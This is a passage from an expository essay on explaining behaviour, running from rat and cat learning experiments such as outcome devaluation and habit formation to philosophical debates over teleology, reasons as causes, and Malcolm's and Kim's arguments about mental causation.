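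Guthrie and George Horton tested this on cats in a glass-fronted box, where moving a pole in any direction opened the door. They photographed each cat at the moment of escape. Each cat tended to repeat its own method in great detail, often rubbing its head or flank against the pole in the same posture. If cats learned only results, they would have no reason to repeat the same movements so closely.

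Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard suggested in 1979 that the cats had been greeting Guthrie and Horton, who were watching from where the cats could see them. Domestic cats greet people by rubbing against things. Moore and Stuttard found that cats rubbed a pole in the same stereotyped way when a person was in view, even though this did not open a door or earn them food. The cats did not rub the pole when nobody was in view.

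This removes what had looked like the best evidence that animals learn exact movements. It doesn't support Tolman either, since a cat that rubs a pole because it sees a person may not be trying to open anything.

### Changing the reward

Several experiments from the same period suggested that animals remember what they have been working for. Maier and Schneirla describe one by Elliott, who ran thirsty rats through a maze to water. On the tenth day he made them hungry instead and put food at the end. They ran much worse that day, before they could have known about the food. The next day they were hungry again and ran as well as ever. In another experiment, Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him put a piece of banana under a container, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys that normally ate lettuce refused it and behaved as if surprised.

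Maier and Schneirla concluded that a rat running a maze responds to memories of food as well as to its immediate surroundings. But Hull could explain Elliott's result differently. On his theory, thirst is a stimulus connected with every step of the run, and changing thirst to hunger removed it. The rats may have run badly because part of their usual stimulus was missing, not because they expected water they no longer wanted.

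Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson dealt with this problem in an experiment they published in 1981, using a method known as outcome devaluation:

1. *Train the animal.* Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind that arrived whether they pressed or not.
2. *Spoil the outcome.* With no lever present, the experimenters gave some rats the food they had worked for and then injected lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats became ill after eating the free food.
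3. *Test without reward.* The lever returned, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had pressed for food, eaten both kinds and been ill, so neither general sickness nor a change in hunger can explain the difference. The test had to be unrewarded because a rat that received the food it now disliked after pressing could have learned during the test to stop.

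If the food had merely strengthened a connection between the lever and pressing, making the rats ill afterwards should not have changed that connection, because they had never pressed the lever and then received a food they disliked. To press less, they had to combine what they had learned from pressing with what they later learned from being ill. Dickinson therefore called their pressing goal-directed. He took it to depend on both the rat's knowledge that pressing produces a particular food and the food's current value to the rat.

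The rats may have learned nothing about pressing and only come to associate the sight of the lever with the food. After the illness, the lever might put them off, as a restaurant can put off someone who once had food poisoning there. Dickinson and colleagues tested this in 1996 with a pole that rats could push to the left for one food and to the right for another. When the researchers reduced the value of one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. A general dislike of the pole would have affected both directions equally.

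### Actions that turn into habits

Dickinson contrasted goal-directed actions with habits, which a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. In 1982 Adams found that the same lever press could be either, depending on the amount of practice. After the food was spoiled, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as before, even though they disliked the food just as much.

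How an animal earns its reward also affects whether it forms a habit. Rats tend to stay sensitive to devaluation if each reward requires a certain number of presses, because pressing faster brings more food. They form habits more readily if food becomes available only after a delay, because extra presses then gain them little. Dickinson suggested that animals act for a goal while they experience a connection between how much they do and how much they get, and that after long training they press so steadily that they no longer experience it.

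Overtraining does not always have this effect. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training with more than one response and more than one kind of food. Rats that have to choose between outcomes may keep those outcomes in mind.

This resembles the behaviour of the rats that first went to a place and later repeated a turn. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the region that Goodman identifies as the main basis of response learning, also makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. But going to a place is not necessarily goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from a chick at twice the speed the chick ran towards it, and came closer if the chick walked away. The chicks kept chasing it. If they had been acting on knowledge of what running towards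 the bowl achieved, they should have learned to back away.

For this reason, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that behaviour should pass two tests before it is explained by belief and desire. It must depend on whether the action produces the outcome, and on whether the animal currently wants that outcome. Chasing the bowl fails the first test, which concerns belief, and the overtrained lever press fails the second, which concerns desire.

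### Trying to give people habits

Researchers have found the effect of overtraining surprisingly hard to show in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty taught volunteers to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

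Sanne de Wit and colleagues could not produce a similar effect. In five experiments they reported in 2018, longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in the value of what they were earning. Eva Pool and colleagues ran a larger study in several laboratories and reported in 2022 that longer training had no general effect either.

People do have habits outside the laboratory. In a 2011 study, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema visitors either fresh or week-old popcorn. Visitors who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, they ate less of the stale kind. A few days of pressing buttons may not build habits as strong as those built by years of going to the cinema. Volunteers may also think about what the experimenter wants, especially when one snack has suddenly lost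 its value.

In a 2019 experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, volunteers practised pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols, and then had to learn a rearranged set of pairings. When they had enough time, they could follow the new rule. When they had to answer very quickly, those with extensive practice tended to press the old key. This suggests that training can build a habit which people usually manage to override before it affects what they do. However, the experiment did not test whether people keep working for something they no longer want.

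Rani Gera, Segev Barak and Tom Schonberg moved the experiment onto a smartphone app, which people could open at any time of day to win rewards. They reported that longer training did make participants less sensitive to devaluation. This gives some support to Dickinson's distinction, but it is one positive result after a series of negative ones, and it may depend on features of the app. The evidence that repetition alone turns goal-directed actions into habits is much weaker in people than in rats.

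### Why skilled movements vary

Even after practice, a skilled person's movements vary from one repetition to the next. In the 1920s the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein filmed workers striking a chisel with a hammer and found that the movement of the hammer's tip varied less from blow to blow than the movements of the arm joints would suggest. A movement at the shoulder might correct an error at the elbow.

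Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan explained this in 2002 with a theory called optimal feedback control. They proposed that the brain corrects only those deviations in a movement that threaten its result. On an older view, the brain plans a path for the limb and corrects every deviation from it. Leaving harmless deviations alone is better because corrections take effort and add errors of their own, as the random noise in a muscle's output grows with the strength of the command.

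Suppose you have to press on a scale with two fingers, with a total force of 10 units. Let *e* be the amount by which the present total falls short, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the corrections made by the fingers. A simple measure of the total cost is

(*e* − *u*₁ − *u*₂)² + *k*(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

The first part penalises missing the target, and the second penalises corrections for the effort they take and the noise they add. The total is smallest when each finger corrects by *e*/(2 + *k*).

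If the fingers press with forces of 6 and 4, the total is right, so *e* is zero and neither finger should change its force. Forcing both to 5 would add 2*k* to the cost without improving the total. If they press with forces of 5 and 3, the total is 2 units short. When *k* is 0.5, each finger should add 0.8, which brings the forces to 5.8 and 3.8. The difference between them is still 2, because the best correction depends only on the total. Over many attempts, the difference will drift while the total stays close to 10.

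Todorov and Jordan also asked people to move a hand through a series of targets. The path varied less at the targets than between them. When the experimenters added targets along the path people already tended to take, the variation between the original targets shrank. The average movement was much the same in both cases, so a fixed plan for that movement would not explain why people controlled it differently.

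An investigator who chooses the cost function after seeing a movement can make almost any movement look optimal, just as Hull could explain why a rat gave up by saying that its second habit had been weak. Todorov and Jordan avoided this in the target experiment by changing the task and predicting where the variation would fall.

### Can a response be defined by its effect?

Many philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s thought that the variety of movements in an action defeated behaviourism. Place reconstructed their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

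1. A person can do the same thing on two occasions with entirely different movements.
2. Whatever explains the difference between the movements does not explain why they achieve the same result.
3. Stimulus-response theories can explain only the recurrence of the same movements.
4. So actions need a different kind of explanation from the one such theories give.

Place rejected the third premise. Skinner's theory concerns operants, which are classes of behaviour defined by their effect on the surroundings. For example, a lever press counts as one whichever paw the rat uses. Place also found behaviour classified by its results in an experiment where people drove a toy train. The psychologist Donald Broadbent analysed their behaviour in causal terms, but divided it into segments by the state each one ended in, not by the movement involved.

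An experimenter cannot choose arbitrarily which effect defines a class of responses. If any shared effect were enough, cigarette smoking and a drought would count as doing the same thing because both kill many people. Skinner proposed grouping responses in whichever way yields orderly laws. Presses with the left paw and presses with the right belong together if they become more frequent under the same conditions. In a phrase that Place quoted, such a class follows the "natural lines of fracture" in behaviour.

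This is a good reply to the philosophers' argument because it lets a psychologist accept that rats repeat results when they swim or roll through a maze, without crediting them with beliefs. Optimal feedback control theory also supports Place, since the finger example needs only a target, a cost function and noisy muscles. Skinner even claimed that operant behaviour is "essentially the field of purpose". *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976) argues that this claim gains limited support from the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of explanation by goals, although Taylor regarded behaviourism as mechanistic.

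The reply creates a problem for Hull, because a psychologist who classifies responses by their effects is no longer starting from colourless movements, even if she never mentions a desire.

Devaluation is harder for Skinner to explain. Treating every way of pressing the lever as the same response does not explain why one group of Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed it less than the other. In both groups, pressing had produced food and had never produced illness. If only the past consequences of pressing mattered, both groups should have pressed equally.

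Skinner could widen the law to include what happened when the rats ate the food elsewhere. The law would then be that a rat presses less if pressing has produced a certain food and that food has since been followed by illness. This law refers only to things an experimenter can observe and control, so devaluation does not refute Skinner's view that psychology can do without inner causes. But it connects two experiences the rat had at different times, and something in the rat must have preserved the first until the second could affect it. Skinner would leave it to physiologists to find out what that was, whereas Dickinson thought psychologists could say.

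It is less certain that this counts as a belief. Perhaps the thought of pressing brings the food to mind, the thought of the food brings back the nausea, and the nausea holds the rat back. In that chain of associations, the rat never judges that pressing causes food. The experiment with the pole shows only that the chain must begin with a particular push. Tolman didn't worry much about such questions. In a 1946 paper, reprinted as Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1992), he and his colleagues defined "expects food at location L" by which path a rat runs down under specified conditions. On that definition, an expectation is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which even Skinner might have accepted.

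Still, devaluation gives explanations based on wants a defence against the charge of circularity. The experimenter changes what the rat wants, checks the change by seeing whether it will eat the food, and then predicts how often it will press the lever. Her evidence of what the rat wants therefore does not come from its lever pressing. The prediction can also turn out false, as it did after 500 rewards.

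## Explaining an action by its goal or by the agent's reasons

An experimenter who spoils a rat's food can predict that the rat will press the lever less, because it no longer wants the food. It is less clear what kind of explanation that "because" introduces. People might explain the woman's vote by saying that she raised her hand in order to get the motion passed, or that she raised it because she wanted the motion to pass. Alston (1986) noticed that such wordings suggest different theories, even though they sound interchangeable. "In order to" seems to explain an action by a future goal, while "because she wanted" suggests an earlier state of mind that could be one of the action's causes.

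### Taylor's laws about goals

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued against behaviourists that explanation by goals can be scientific. In Taylor's sense, an explanation is teleological if it accounts for a piece of behaviour by the fact that the situation just before it required that behaviour for a goal to come about. The corresponding law is that the behaviour occurs whenever a situation requires it for that goal.

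Suppose a motion needs one more vote, and the chair asks those in favour to raise a hand. G is the passing of the motion, S is the situation at that moment, and B is the woman's raising her hand. If the chair had asked those in favour to stand, S would have required her to stand for the motion to pass, and the same law predicts that she would have stood.

This law explains the woman's action by a fact that already holds when she raises her hand, which is that the motion needs her vote to pass. An observer can check this before she acts by counting hands and reading the rules of the meeting. The explanation does not require a later event to cause an earlier one, and it holds even if the motion never passes. Taylor thought that behaviourists mistook a purpose for an extra cause, hidden in the mind, that moves the body, and then objected that nobody could observe it. On his account, to say that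 the woman acts for a purpose is to say what form of law her behaviour follows, without positing anything extra.

Taylor counted these laws as causal, because an earlier situation brings about the behaviour, but not as mechanistic, because mechanistic laws do not refer to goals. He thought they met the usual standards of science, since scientists can use them to work out what would have to change for something else to happen, and can go on to ask whether deeper laws explain them. A deeper law might be mechanistic, like Newton's principle of inertia, which does not single out a direction of motion in the way that a teleological law singles out a result. For Taylor, behaviour is purposive only if the most basic laws governing it are teleological. Only research could settle whether they are, and he concluded that the evidence so far was insufficient.

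The word "required" is a problem when an agent can reach a goal in more than one way. If either hand will do, the situation does not require the right one, so the goal explains why the woman raised a hand but not why she raised her right hand. Taylor accepted this as a weaker form of explanation. He thought we could get a stronger one by narrowing the goal to include how she achieves it. But "she raised her right hand in order to vote with her right hand" is hardly informative unless we have separate evidence of the narrower goal, such as a remark that her left shoulder hurts.

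Facts about the situation are also not enough to explain what people do. Suppose the woman mishears the chair and thinks he is asking for votes against. The motion can pass only if she raises her hand, but she keeps it down in order to help it pass. Taylor therefore held that the explanation depends on whether the agent sees the situation as requiring B for G. We must also describe the action as she understands it, because an observer who recorded only that her hand stayed down would group her with the motion's opponents.

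This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because what the woman heard is harder to check than a count of hands. Taylor replied that mental states are not necessarily unobservable, and that we can often see what state of mind someone is in. This is true of someone who looks puzzled, but less obviously true of someone who has misheard and is content.

### Patterns in behaviour and patterns in the nerves

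The physiologist Denis Noble criticised Taylor's book in print in 1967. Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* that he thought Taylor's theory required a gap in nature, because it seemed to allow behaviour to differ without a corresponding difference in the nervous system.

Taylor replied that he needed no such gap. Suppose that neural event E₁ accompanies behaviour B₁, E₂ accompanies B₂, and so on. The behaviours may form a pattern that explains them, for example because each was what the goal required, while the neural events show no order that would help to explain the behaviour. Noble answered that this made the validity of teleological explanation a conceptual question rather than an empirical one, and he still thinks so.

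Noble's answer seems only half right. Physiologists can find out whether the neural events are disordered, and they may discover an unexpected order. But they cannot learn from the correlations whether a pattern that appears only in behaviour should count as an explanation.

Noble himself has come to think it often does. One of his examples is the giant nerve fibre that squid use to escape predators by jet propulsion. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won the Nobel Prize for their mathematical model of the impulse in this fibre. J. Z. Young, who had discovered the fibre, is said to have remarked that this was a bit like giving a prize to the typewriter rather than the author. The model predicts that thick fibres conduct faster than thin ones, but only the need to escape explains why squid have a fast one. However, this is a purpose in the sense of what evolution favoured, and it would explain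 the fibre even if squid had no view of their situation.

Taylor also thought that if an action is purposive, certain causal explanations of it must be false. Sher (1975), in *Charles Taylor on purpose and causation*, argued that this does not follow, because all actions could still have causes even if Taylor was right about what purpose is.

### When a law about goals is worth having

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett rebuilt Taylor's theory so that it no longer competes with physiology. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, calls an animal "A/G" if its situation and its construction are such that doing A soon will get it G. His law is that an animal whose goal is G does A if it *registers* that it is A/G. An animal whose goal is to eat will kill when it registers that killing will get it food, and climb when it registers that climbing will. The law requires registration because no animal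 does whatever would in fact get it food. If an experimenter decided to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, it would not do this unless something informed it of the arrangement. Bennett treated belief as one sophisticated kind of registration.

Bennett's main question was when we are entitled to use such a law, given that each movement may also have a mechanistic explanation. He answered that we may use it when it covers a class of events that no one mechanistic generalisation covers. If one mechanistic generalisation covers the same class, or perhaps even if two or three together do, we should prefer the mechanistic explanation, because its concepts apply more widely.

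For example, suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards, but all its escapes are accounted for by the fact that it makes a certain movement, which an anatomist can define, whenever it meets a certain smell, which a chemist can define. Then mentioning leopards and escape adds nothing to the explanation. To test for this, Bennett proposed giving the animal some other evidence of a leopard and arranging things so that its usual movement no longer leads to safety. If it still escapes, either at once or after a few trials, the law about leopards covers cases that the law about smells does not.

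Macfarlane's rats pass the part of this test that concerns movements, because they still knew their way when they had to run instead of swim. Hershberger's chicks fail it, because they kept chasing the bowl as it moved away.

This criterion is better than Taylor's because it lets us explain an action by its goal before we know the most basic laws. Its weakness is that it relies on counting generalisations, and a mechanist could join three of them with "or" and count the result as one. Bennett needs a reason to rule this out, perhaps that the combined law would not have led anyone to expect the fourth case.

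Taylor's analysis also gave Skinner some unintended help. *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* argues that Taylor's analysis clarifies how Skinner's operants differ from the conditioning that Pavlov studied, in which a stimulus comes to trigger a reaction such as salivation, and that Taylor was wrong to treat all behaviourist research as mechanistic. A rat that presses a lever with whichever paw is free does look more like Taylor's voter than like Pavlov's dog. But Skinner explained the press by what pressing has produced in the past, while Taylor would explain it by what the situation now requires, so their explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter spoils the food.

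### Melden's argument that wants are not causes

Many philosophers of the time thought that the other reading, on which a want is a cause of the action, was simply a mistake. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not give Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) contains a well-known argument for this view:

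1. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect.
2. Desires and motives are not logically distinct from actions, because nobody could grasp what a desire or a motive is without the concept of an action.
3. So desires and motives do not cause the actions they explain.

The first premise comes from David Hume, who held that we learn what causes what from experience, not logic. The second resembles the complaint that explaining actions by wants is circular, but Melden concluded from it instead that such explanations are sound and not causal.

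*Functional Explanations* (2014) shows how the same connection can support a larger claim, that explaining actions is fundamentally different from explaining nature. On one standard account, the natural sciences explain an event by bringing it under a general law. But if someone's beliefs and desires are conceptually connected with her action, we don't need a law to link them. Explaining an action would then not require the laws of action that a psychologist might look for.

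Melden's own example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. "He is signalling" explains the action by describing it more fully, just as "he is pumping water" explains what the man at the pump is doing with his arm. Raising the arm and signalling are the same event, and an event cannot cause itself.

### Davidson's reply

Donald Davidson answered Melden and others in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He began by defining someone's "primary reason" for an action as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which can be described in four ways. His desire to have the light on and his belief about the switch give his reason for flipping it, but not a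 reason for alerting the prowler.

Davidson agreed with Melden that a reason often explains an action by redescribing it. When we learn why someone said or did something, we may see it as a lie, the repayment of a debt or a move in chess. But redescribing an event does not rule out a causal explanation of it. When we learn that an injury is a burn, for example, we redescribe it in terms of its cause.

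He then attacked the premise that cause and effect must be logically distinct. Logical connections hold between descriptions of events, but one event causes another however we describe them. Suppose that faulty wiring caused a fire. If we describe the wiring as "the cause of the fire", it follows logically that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the wiring is still a cause. Similarly, "it was water-soluble and was placed in water" implies "it dissolved", but placing the thing in water still caused it to dissolve.

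Wants are less closely connected with actions than solubility is with dissolving. A man can want the light on and never turn it on. His want may also show in his feelings and in actions other than the one we are trying to explain.

These points refute the inference from a conceptual connection to the absence of a causal one, but they do not show that reasons *are* causes. Davidson argued for that separately. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. The woman at the meeting may want the motion to pass and also want to please her employer, who supports it. Either desire would make sense of her vote, yet she may have voted only to please her employer. Davidson's own example is someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may even be wrong about which motive made him do it.

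Davidson proposed that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* describes this as the only way, in Davidson's view, to distinguish that reason from the others the agent had. In 1963 he made the point more as a challenge to Melden. Melden could say that the reason and the action fit into a larger pattern, but reasons that played no part in producing the action also fit into it. If the pattern that explains the action is not cause and effect, Melden had to say what it is.

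Critics also objected that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson agreed that every case of causation must fall under a law, but denied that the law must be stated in the same words as the explanation. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law that covers them would not mention newspaper pages. Likewise, the law that covers the woman's vote may be about her nerves. Davidson later developed this idea into anomalous monism, a theory of mind and body.

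Finally, Melden feared that if a person's desires cause her movements, she is a helpless victim of what happens in her. Davidson thought this fear came from imagining that every cause has somebody behind it, but a desire that causes a woman to vote is not another person making her do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that the causal view of reasons is still dominant. But the view has a problem that Davidson himself made famous.

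### The climber

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. They are the kind of attitudes that would give him a reason to let go, and they cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally.

In what philosophers call a deviant causal chain, an agent's reason causes behavior that matches it, but in the wrong way, so the agent does not act for that reason. An action done for a reason must therefore both match the reason and result from it in the right way. It is difficult to define the right way without simply saying "the way in which reasons cause intentional actions".

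The philosopher D. M. Armstrong suggested that events must follow the course the agent had worked out. This may help with deviations outside the body, as when a gunman causes his victim's death but not with the bullet. In the climber's case, though, the deviation occurs before his hands move. Davidson also did not think it would help to add that the want and the belief must first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold, since that further want could unnerve him too.

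Another suggestion is that an agent directly guides what she does intentionally. Someone who uses her good right arm to push her paralysed left arm guides the left one only indirectly. Alfred Mele proposed that the intention must start and sustain the movement without any other action in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this because the muscle contractions that move a limb may themselves count as actions, in which case most ordinary movements would fail the test.

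Perhaps the climber's letting go was unintentional because his hands would not have adjusted to circumstances. If the rope had caught on his glove, he would only have gone on trembling, whereas a man letting go on purpose would have shaken it free. This fits Todorov and Jordan's evidence that people correct the errors that threaten the result of a movement. It is probably the most promising approach for a causal theorist, since correcting errors is a causal process. But reflexes also correct errors, so she would still have to explain what makes a correction the agent's own.

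In 1963 Davidson believed that someone could spell out "the right way" without circularity. He later despaired of doing so, but he still held that reasons are causes. The climber example is no reason to abandon that view, because it shows only that being a cause isn't enough.

### Goals without causes

Scott Sehon's *Teleological Realism* (2005) returns to explaining actions with "in order to" and rejects the causal view altogether. Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* (2007) sets out the theory before criticising it. Sehon holds that when we say Joan went to the kitchen in order to get a glass of wine, we identify the state of affairs her behaviour was directed at, but not what produced it. On his view, her brain produced the behaviour, and a physiologist can explain how.

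Two principles guide such explanations: agents act in ways appropriate to their goals and have goals that are of value, given their circumstances, what they have reason to believe and their states of mind. Sehon thought the behaviour of cats is rich enough for these principles to apply, since being fed and being let out are plausibly good from a cat's point of view. He thought a wasp has no such system of values and that its evolutionary niche adequately explains its behaviour.

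Sehon responds to Davidson's challenge by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the woman's vote for the motion would have helped to pass it but displeased her employer. If she would still have voted for it, she was voting for the sake of the motion, and if she would have voted against it, she was voting to please her employer. In Sehon's view, these answers are supported by the account of her behaviour that makes the most rational sense, not by a hidden cause.

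He rejects causes mainly because he believes physical science will eventually give a complete causal history of every bodily movement. Beliefs could then be causes only if they were brain states, and he argues that they are not. The drawback is that he has to accept the success of everyday explanation as a brute fact that science leaves unexplained.

Stoutland thinks that Sehon has reintroduced causes without noticing. To say that Joan would not have gone to the kitchen without that goal is to say what her going depended on, which Stoutland considers a causal claim. He follows Anscombe, who held that an effect derives from its cause and that a cause need not make its effect inevitable. For example, Klaus may give money to a beggar because she is poor, even though he might pass her by tomorrow in exactly similar circumstances and no law need connect her poverty to his giving.

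Sehon could reply that not all dependence is causal. If a man had not died, his wife would not have become a widow, but his death does not cause her to be a widow the way a blow causes a bruise. So Stoutland also needs his further claim that a reason *produces* the action, which is plausible but which Sehon denies.

Stoutland's other objection is that we often act for a reason without pursuing any further goal. A man might wave at a friend across the street because the friend waved at him. "Waving" already describes his movement by what he intended, and the friend's wave explains why he intended it. On another day he might wave to get a taxi, and then the explanation would also include a goal. Stoutland admits that one could force every case into the form of means and ends, for instance by saying that the man waved in order to return a greeting, but he thinks this distorts them.

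Stoutland also disagrees with Davidson about what a reason is. Davidson thinks it is a pair of mental states, while Stoutland thinks it is what the agent responds to in the world, such as the beggar's poverty. Glock regards this as the real conflict between Davidson and the followers of Wittgenstein, who otherwise have more in common than people suppose. Stoutland's view has difficulty with cases where the agent is mistaken. If the beggar is secretly rich, there is no poverty for Klaus to respond to, so Stoutland has to explain the gift by how things appeared to Klaus, which brings his view rather close to Davidson's.

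The dispute may partly arise from treating all purposive actions alike. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines someone who sees the last bus about to leave and runs for it. He may not have thought about reaching the bus in time or getting the driver to see him and wait, and may have felt only dismay at missing it. Butterfill thinks that such an action can happen because it is in fact a reasonable way to achieve its purpose. Explanation by goals suits this case. Other actions happen because the agent takes them to be reasonable, as when Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up, aware that she likes them. These are better explained by the agent's own reasons.

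### What a list of movements leaves out

Stoutland points out that when a person jumps from a high window, the law of gravity explains the event as an object falling but not as a person jumping. Similarly, a complete list of the movements at the meeting would include the woman's arm going up and the arm of a man stretching behind her, perhaps to the same angle, but it would not show that she was voting. We learn that from her reason, along with why voting seemed worth doing to her.

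It also lets us predict what the woman will do if voting requires different movements. Suppose the society holds its next ballot by post. Anyone who knows that she wants a similar motion to pass, and that she knows the new rules, will expect her to mark a paper and put it in an envelope, although no movement on the list resembles this. The prediction is rough because, as Davidson stressed, a want is only one consideration among many, and she may care more about something else.

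## Whether neural causes leave intentional states anything to explain

Sehon denied that reasons are causes partly because he expected physical science to give a complete causal history of every bodily movement. Many philosophers who think reasons are causes expect the same. But if the signals in the woman's motor nerves are enough to raise her arm, it is hard to see what her wanting the motion to pass could add. Philosophers have developed this worry into the exclusion argument, according to which a complete neural cause leaves no room for a separate mental one.

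### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a complete neurophysiological theory that explains and predicts every human movement not caused by an outside force, such as somebody pushing your arm up. Its laws have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", and contain no terms for desires or intentions. He used "mechanism" for the view that such a theory is true.

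In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and the man climbs a ladder to get it back. The argument runs as follows:

1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural states are sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. If they are sufficient, he would have moved in the same way without any intention of getting his hat.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have occurred without it.
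4. So if mechanism is true, the man's intention did not cause his movements.

Melden would have answered that the two explanations don't compete, because neurophysiology explains movements and intentions explain actions. Malcolm thought they did. Suppose a man turns a knob and a door opens, but we learn that a hidden electric device opened it and that turning the knob had no effect on the device. We can no longer say that he opened the door. If another device turned the knob, he didn't turn it either. He may insist that he at least moved his hand, but if mechanism is true, the motion of his hand also has a complete cause that doesn't include his intention.

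Malcolm saw that the hand differs from the door. A person normally opens a door by turning its knob, and here the device kept the turning from having that effect, but a person doesn't normally do anything else to make his hand move. Malcolm still concluded that a consistent mechanist should say the man moved his hand only in the sense that a sleeper moves his.

Malcolm also rejected some people's view that explanations by intentions could survive as a rough version of deeper neural ones. Suppose that going without food for a certain number of hours always makes people hungry, but only because it starves their cells. This rule depends on a law about cells, and would fail if the cells stayed nourished. But Malcolm thought it true by definition that someone who aims at a result, and believes that a certain act is necessary for it, will do that act if nothing interferes. Such a truth can't depend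 on a law of nature. So if mechanism is true, the principle remains true but applies to nobody, because states that never affected behaviour would not be intentions or desires.

Malcolm thought it highly plausible that without purposes there could be no intentional behaviour of any kind. Intentional acts with no further purpose might seem to be an exception. A driver who suddenly brakes, for example, may have formed no intention beforehand. In Malcolm's view, the intention in such a case is part of what makes the braking an action, not a cause of it, so mechanism might seem not to rule it out. But intentional activities have parts that people do for the sake of the whole. Someone painting a wall dips the brush in order to paint, and without purposes there could be no painting.

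This led Malcolm to a paradox. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism is true, nobody can assert that it is. By contrast, I can't truly say that I am unconscious, but someone else can say it of me. Malcolm did not claim that the paradox refutes mechanism. He thought that a world of creatures whose movements all had purely neural explanations was possible, but that no creature in it could assert that this was the case.

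The second step is the weakest. Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that even if neural states are sufficient for behaviour, intentions may still be necessary for it. When a floor collapses under a crowd of dancers, their exact weights and positions are together sufficient for the collapse. It doesn't follow that the floor would have collapsed without the crowd, because those dancers in those positions *are* the crowd. Likewise, perhaps the man would not have been in that neural state without the intention.

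Malcolm had anticipated one version of this reply, which identifies the intention with the neural state. He thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain. He also rejected the view that the neural state causes both the intention and the climbing, since people might then always do the opposite of what they intended. Goldman's point requires neither view. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he was not entirely convinced by his own argument and had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible.

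### Kim's argument

Jaegwon Kim refined the argument from the late 1980s onwards and aimed it at nonreductive physicalism. On this view, mental properties are not identical with physical ones, but they *supervene* on them, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Applied to the vote, the argument has five premises:

1. *Distinctness.* Wanting the motion to pass is not the same property as any neural property, since different neural states can realise it.
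2. *Supervenience.* The woman's want supervenes on her neural state.
3. *Completeness.* Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and for the rising of her arm that cause is her neural state.
4. *Exclusion.* If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect too, unless the effect is overdetermined, as a death is when two gunmen each fire a fatal shot.
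5. *No overdetermination.* Actions are not routinely overdetermined in this way.

It follows that her wanting the motion to pass did not cause her arm to rise. Kim found this unacceptable. As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains, he held that there are mental causes, and so rejected nonreductive physicalism. If the woman's want is a neural property, no separate neural cause competes with it. But anyone who identifies wants with neural properties must answer the argument from multiple realisation, perhaps by saying that hunger in a human and hunger in an octopus are different properties.

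The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the usual defence of completeness, which is that scientists have found physical causes for a great many physical events and have never needed to posit an irreducibly mental one. Lynne Rudder Baker answered that we should give up completeness if it conflicts with well-established explanations that cite the mind. Her response is bold because physiologists would then have to expect bodily movements without sufficient physical causes, and nobody has demonstrated one.

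The ban on overdetermination is easier to challenge. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a brain and an immaterial soul independently produced the same movement every time anyone acted. But a want that supervenes on a neural state is not independent of it. The woman could not have been in exactly that neural state without the want, whereas either gunman could have fired alone. A physicalist can therefore say that the want and the neural state are both causes without supposing any coincidence.

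The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the exclusion principle as the claim that events cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a nerve signal and the muscle contraction it triggers may each be sufficient for the same movement. Kim's version is safer because it concerns only a property and the properties that supervene on it.

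### Davidson's single event

Davidson had proposed a way to keep mental causes before Kim wrote. In "Mental Events" (1970), he defended three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

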